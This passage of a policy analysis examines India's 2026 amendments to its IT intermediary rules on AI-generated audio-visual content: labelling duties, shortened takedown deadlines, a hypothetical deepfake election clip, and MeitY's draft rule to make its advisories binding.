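MeitY anticipated the concern that platforms might lose safe harbour by screening so much content. Under the new Rule 2(1B), removing content to comply with the Rules, including by automated means, does not breach the conditions for that protection. Nanda doubts that a rule can promise this, because section 79 protects services that do not select or modify what they carry, and the amendment makes platforms do something close to both. The 2021 Rules already contained a similar assurance, but compulsory checking before publication makes the conflict with section 79 more serious. The Bombay High Court struck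 down the government's fact-check clause partly because MeitY had exceeded its powers under the same Act.

Private WhatsApp messages are probably outside Rule 4(1A), which concerns content that users display, upload or publish. WhatsApp's public channels fit that wording much better. Rule 3(3) also mentions transmitting and sharing, so it could be read to cover messaging apps, but a company that cannot read a message has no reasonable way to check whether it is SGI.

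### What changed from the October draft

MeitY had published a draft for comment on 22 October 2025. JSA compares it with the final text.

| Subject | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any kind of information | Audio, visual and audio-visual only |
| Exceptions | None | Three |
| Label size | At least 10% of the picture or of the audio's length | "Prominent", with no figure |
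| Main method | Disclosure | Blocking some SGI and labelling the rest |
| Existing takedown deadlines | Unchanged | Cut by half or more |

Industry bodies, including Nasscom, had complained during the consultation that the draft was too broad and technically difficult, and most of the changes favoured them. Dropping the 10% figure was sensible. Nanda says it had no real connection with the purpose of the label, and a strip covering a tenth of every picture would have spoiled harmless images without stopping anyone from cropping it off. But a prominence standard is harder to enforce, because a platform and an official can disagree about what is easy to notice. The Election Commission's October 2025 direction to parties uses the 10% figure, so a party's label could satisfy the platform's rule but be too small for the Commission's.

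Platforms and lawyers have found the deadlines in the last row of the table the hardest part of the amendment to accept. MeitY had left the deadlines out of the draft, so nobody could comment on them in that consultation.

The European Union and China also require labels, but they assign the duties differently. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the company that supplies a generator to give its output a machine-readable mark, and requires anyone who uses the system professionally to make a deepfake to disclose it, with a lighter duty for evident satire and art. A private individual who uploads a fake has no such duty, whereas India's upload question applies to every user. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, are closer to India's, with visible labels, hidden metadata and checks by platforms. They also cover text, and a national standard requires lettering on an image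 to be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. Chinese platforms use different wording for content that is confirmed, possible or suspected AI, depending on the evidence. India has a single label, so a platform cannot use it to express doubt about a clip that its detector has flagged.

### The new deadlines

Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a page on a government information portal, gives the new limits, which replaced those that applied throughout the 2024 election.

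| What starts the clock | Rule | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order, or reasoned notice from an authorised officer | 3(1)(d) | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint by or for the person shown, about nudity, sexual content or impersonation | 3(2)(b) | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Complaint by anyone about most other prohibited content | 3(2)(a) | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other grievance | 3(2)(a) | 15 days | 7 days |

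In MeitY's example of the top row, if an official tells a platform at 11 a.m. to disable a deceptive video, the platform must do so by 2 p.m.

The two-hour limit applies to complaints from the person shown, including complaints about impersonation, which makes it the most important limit for a candidate whose voice someone has cloned. Some summaries describe it wrongly. JSA's summary applies it to "certain law-enforcement requests", and Argus Partners' mentions only intimate imagery.

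Platforms must also now remind users every three months, instead of once a year, of their terms and the penalties for breaking them. The reminder can be in English or any of the 22 languages in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule. In its December 2023 advisory, MeitY had asked for a warning at every login.

### The same false clip under the new rules

Suppose the clip imagined earlier, in which a cloned voice over genuine footage makes a local candidate seem to promise to abolish a popular welfare scheme, appears at 9 a.m. on the Friday before a Monday vote in 2026.

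The process now starts earlier, when the clip is made. An online voice-cloning service covered by Rule 3(3) should refuse to make it, because the clip is likely to deceive people about what a real person said. But the service would have to recognise the candidate's voice or have some other reason for suspicion, and few local candidates are well known enough to be recognised. If the maker uses software on a home computer, nobody has a duty to stop them.

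| Friday | Event | Deadline under the 2024 rules | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | The maker uploads the clip and declares that it is not AI | None | Platform must check before publishing |
| 11 a.m. | The candidate complains of impersonation | Saturday, 11 a.m. | Friday, 1 p.m. |
| Noon | A voter complains that the clip is false | Monday, noon | Saturday, midnight |
| 3 p.m. | An authorised officer sends a notice | Sunday, 3 a.m. | Friday, 6 p.m. |

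If the platform's check misses the clip, the public post can stay up for four hours instead of 26. Every deadline now expires before voting starts, and the platform must decide even an ordinary voter's complaint a day before the polls open. This is a large improvement on public platforms. Sujata Paul's post of the cloned Ranveer Singh was online for three days in April 2024. Under the new limit, a complaint from Singh on the first day should have led to its removal within two hours.

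If a viewer saves the video at 10 a.m. and shares it in WhatsApp groups whose members keep forwarding it, it could be in hundreds of groups by 1 p.m., when the platform has to take down the original. As in 2024, no deadline applies to those copies.

The candidate also has to know about the clip before complaining. The Rashmika Mandanna clip circulated for weeks before anyone exposed it, and in a case like that only the check at upload could help, if it worked.

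### The case for speed and the objections to it

Officials say the 36-hour limit was too slow once content had gone viral, Singh reported in The Pioneer. The argument has merit, because most of a viral post's audience may have seen it by the second day. Victims of faked intimate images have an even stronger claim to quick removal. Argus Partners accepts that limits of two and three hours, though demanding, suit harms that spread so quickly.

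The government's other defence is that since November 2025 a senior officer has had to give written reasons in each notice. A platform can at least see what the official thinks is wrong, but the three-hour deadline leaves it little time to disagree. If it asks for clarification, it may miss the deadline while waiting for an answer.

Critics object mainly to the short time limits. When the rules came out, the Internet Freedom Foundation argued that the limits leave no room for meaningful human review and push platforms towards automatic over-removal. Nanda agrees, and adds that automated tools handle satire badly and often lack the context to understand India's many languages. He and Argus Partners expect smaller companies to suffer most, since they cannot afford reviewers around the clock and may block whatever anyone reports.

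Platforms' incentives support the critics, because a platform risks its safe harbour by wrongly keeping a post but almost nothing by wrongly deleting one. The author of a deleted post can appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee, but the appeal could take most of a campaign or longer. Meta already removes content that officials flag through the Sahyog portal, with no separate human review.

The two-hour limit is open to abuse because anyone who appears in a video can invoke it. If a real recording embarrasses a candidate three days before a vote, the candidate can complain that it is an AI impersonation. The platform then has two hours to decide, but its detector may give an unclear result and a fact-checker may need a day to find the original footage. Removing the recording is the safe choice for the company. In 2024, candidates could only claim that real footage was fake, but the new rule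 gives them a fast way to seek its removal. MeitY could reduce this risk by penalising false complaints or requiring platforms to restore posts quickly when the author supplies the original, but the amendment does neither.

### The draft that would make advisories binding

On 30 March 2026, less than six weeks after the new rules took effect, MeitY proposed a second amendment. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026), reposted by TaxGuru, contains the draft, whose main provision, Rule 3(4), has three parts.

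1. An intermediary must comply with any clarification, advisory, order, direction, standard operating procedure, code of practice or guideline that the ministry issues in writing about how to carry out the duties in Part II of the Rules.
2. Each such document must cite its legal basis, specify which companies it covers and what they have to do, and be consistent with the Act and the Rules.
3. Compliance becomes part of due diligence under section 79, so a company that ignores an advisory could lose safe harbour.

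MeitY justifies the changes on grounds of legal certainty and enforceability, and calls them "clarificatory and procedural in nature". The argument about certainty has some merit. In 2024 companies could not tell whether the advisories bound them, whom they covered or what law they rested on, and the second part of the draft would require the ministry to answer all three questions in writing.

But Rule 3(4) would also make it riskier for a company to refuse to follow an advisory. The 1 March 2024 letter's demand for government permission before launching an unreliable model would probably fail the consistency test, because nothing in the Act lets MeitY license software. Its demand for a status report within 15 days might well pass, since no rule requires or forbids such reports. An advisory can therefore add substantial requirements without contradicting existing law. A company that thought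 an advisory went too far would still have to refuse and wait for a court to decide, as in 2024, but it would risk losing its safe harbour.

Rule 3(4) also raises a constitutional problem. Parliament let the government set conditions for safe harbour only through formal rules, but the proposal would let officials set them by letter. MeitY could then impose a new duty without consultation and enforce it the same day. The ministry gave the public 15 days to comment on the proposal, until 14 April, and promised not to disclose the submissions to anyone. This may encourage candour, but it also keeps the public from knowing who asked for which changes.

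The rest of the draft concerns news. Part III of the Rules contains a code of ethics for online publishers, and a committee of officials hears complaints under it. The draft would extend the committee's authority to news and current affairs posted on platforms by ordinary users, presumably including YouTube commentators. It would also let the ministry refer matters to the committee when nobody had complained. It is hard to justify calling this procedural, because it would put a very large number of people under a system built for publishers.

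The draft has not become law. An official said in August that MeitY might notify Rule 3(4) separately from the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). No notification had been reported by early December, so the ministry's advisories are still not binding.

### Elections, courts and advisories since February

Five assembly elections in the spring of 2026 were the first state polls under the new limits. The Election Commission told platforms to act on unlawful content within three hours, the deadline MeitY had just made compulsory for official notices. The Commission's 2024 limit had covered only parties. A platform has good reason to obey, at least where the notice comes from an officer with authority under Rule 3(1)(d). It is less clear whether the Commission, an independent constitutional body, counts as an "agency" of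 the government under that rule, but it can avoid the question by asking an authorised officer to send the notice.

The short window also applies to posts that have nothing to do with AI, so an official who wants a critical post removed does not need to call it SGI. Without a breakdown of the Sahyog orders by subject, nobody can tell whether the amendment's new definition affected which posts were removed.

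The courts have not yet decided whether officials can compel removal in this way. The four cases that the Supreme Court stayed in July concern the power to issue these notices, which trigger the three-hour limit. If the Court holds that section 79 gives officials no power to order removals, the limit would apply only to court orders and lose most of its practical use. Until then, platforms have to comply with notices whose legal basis is in dispute, and they have three hours to do so instead of 36.

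MeitY returned to advisories in October 2026, during a wave of protests. It urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content and asked for labels, added context and campaigns to inform users, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). The newspaper also reported that the government had extended an order against Bitchat, an app that passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth, before demonstrations planned for 10 October. The Bombay High Court had found "misleading" among the words that were too vague in the fact-check clause. MeitY told platforms that any action they took had to comply with the Act and the Rules. If Rule 3(4) were in force, a request like this could become a condition of safe harbour.

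In early November, the government sent news sites and streaming services an advisory. It asked for more care in nine areas, from putting the time on visuals to AI-generated content, and came less than two weeks after similar directions to private satellite television channels, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026). The advisory addresses a gap in the February amendment, which binds intermediaries. A news site is not an intermediary for its own reports, so it can publish a realistic AI image on its own pages without the label that Rule 3(3) requires of intermediaries. Even the draft Rule 3(4) would not make the advisory binding, because that rule covers only duties under Part II, and publishers come under Part III.

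On 2 December, Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported that MeitY's most recent advisory asked platforms to share government takedown notices with the users whose posts they affect, including the action taken and the alleged violation. Two months earlier, a High Court had held that natural justice requires that users be told about such notices. Users who receive a notice can see which law the official cited and challenge the notice, which few could do before. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under section 69A, whose secrecy Human Rights Watch has criticised. Because MeitY has not adopted Rule 3(4), platforms do not lose safe harbour for ignoring the advisory.
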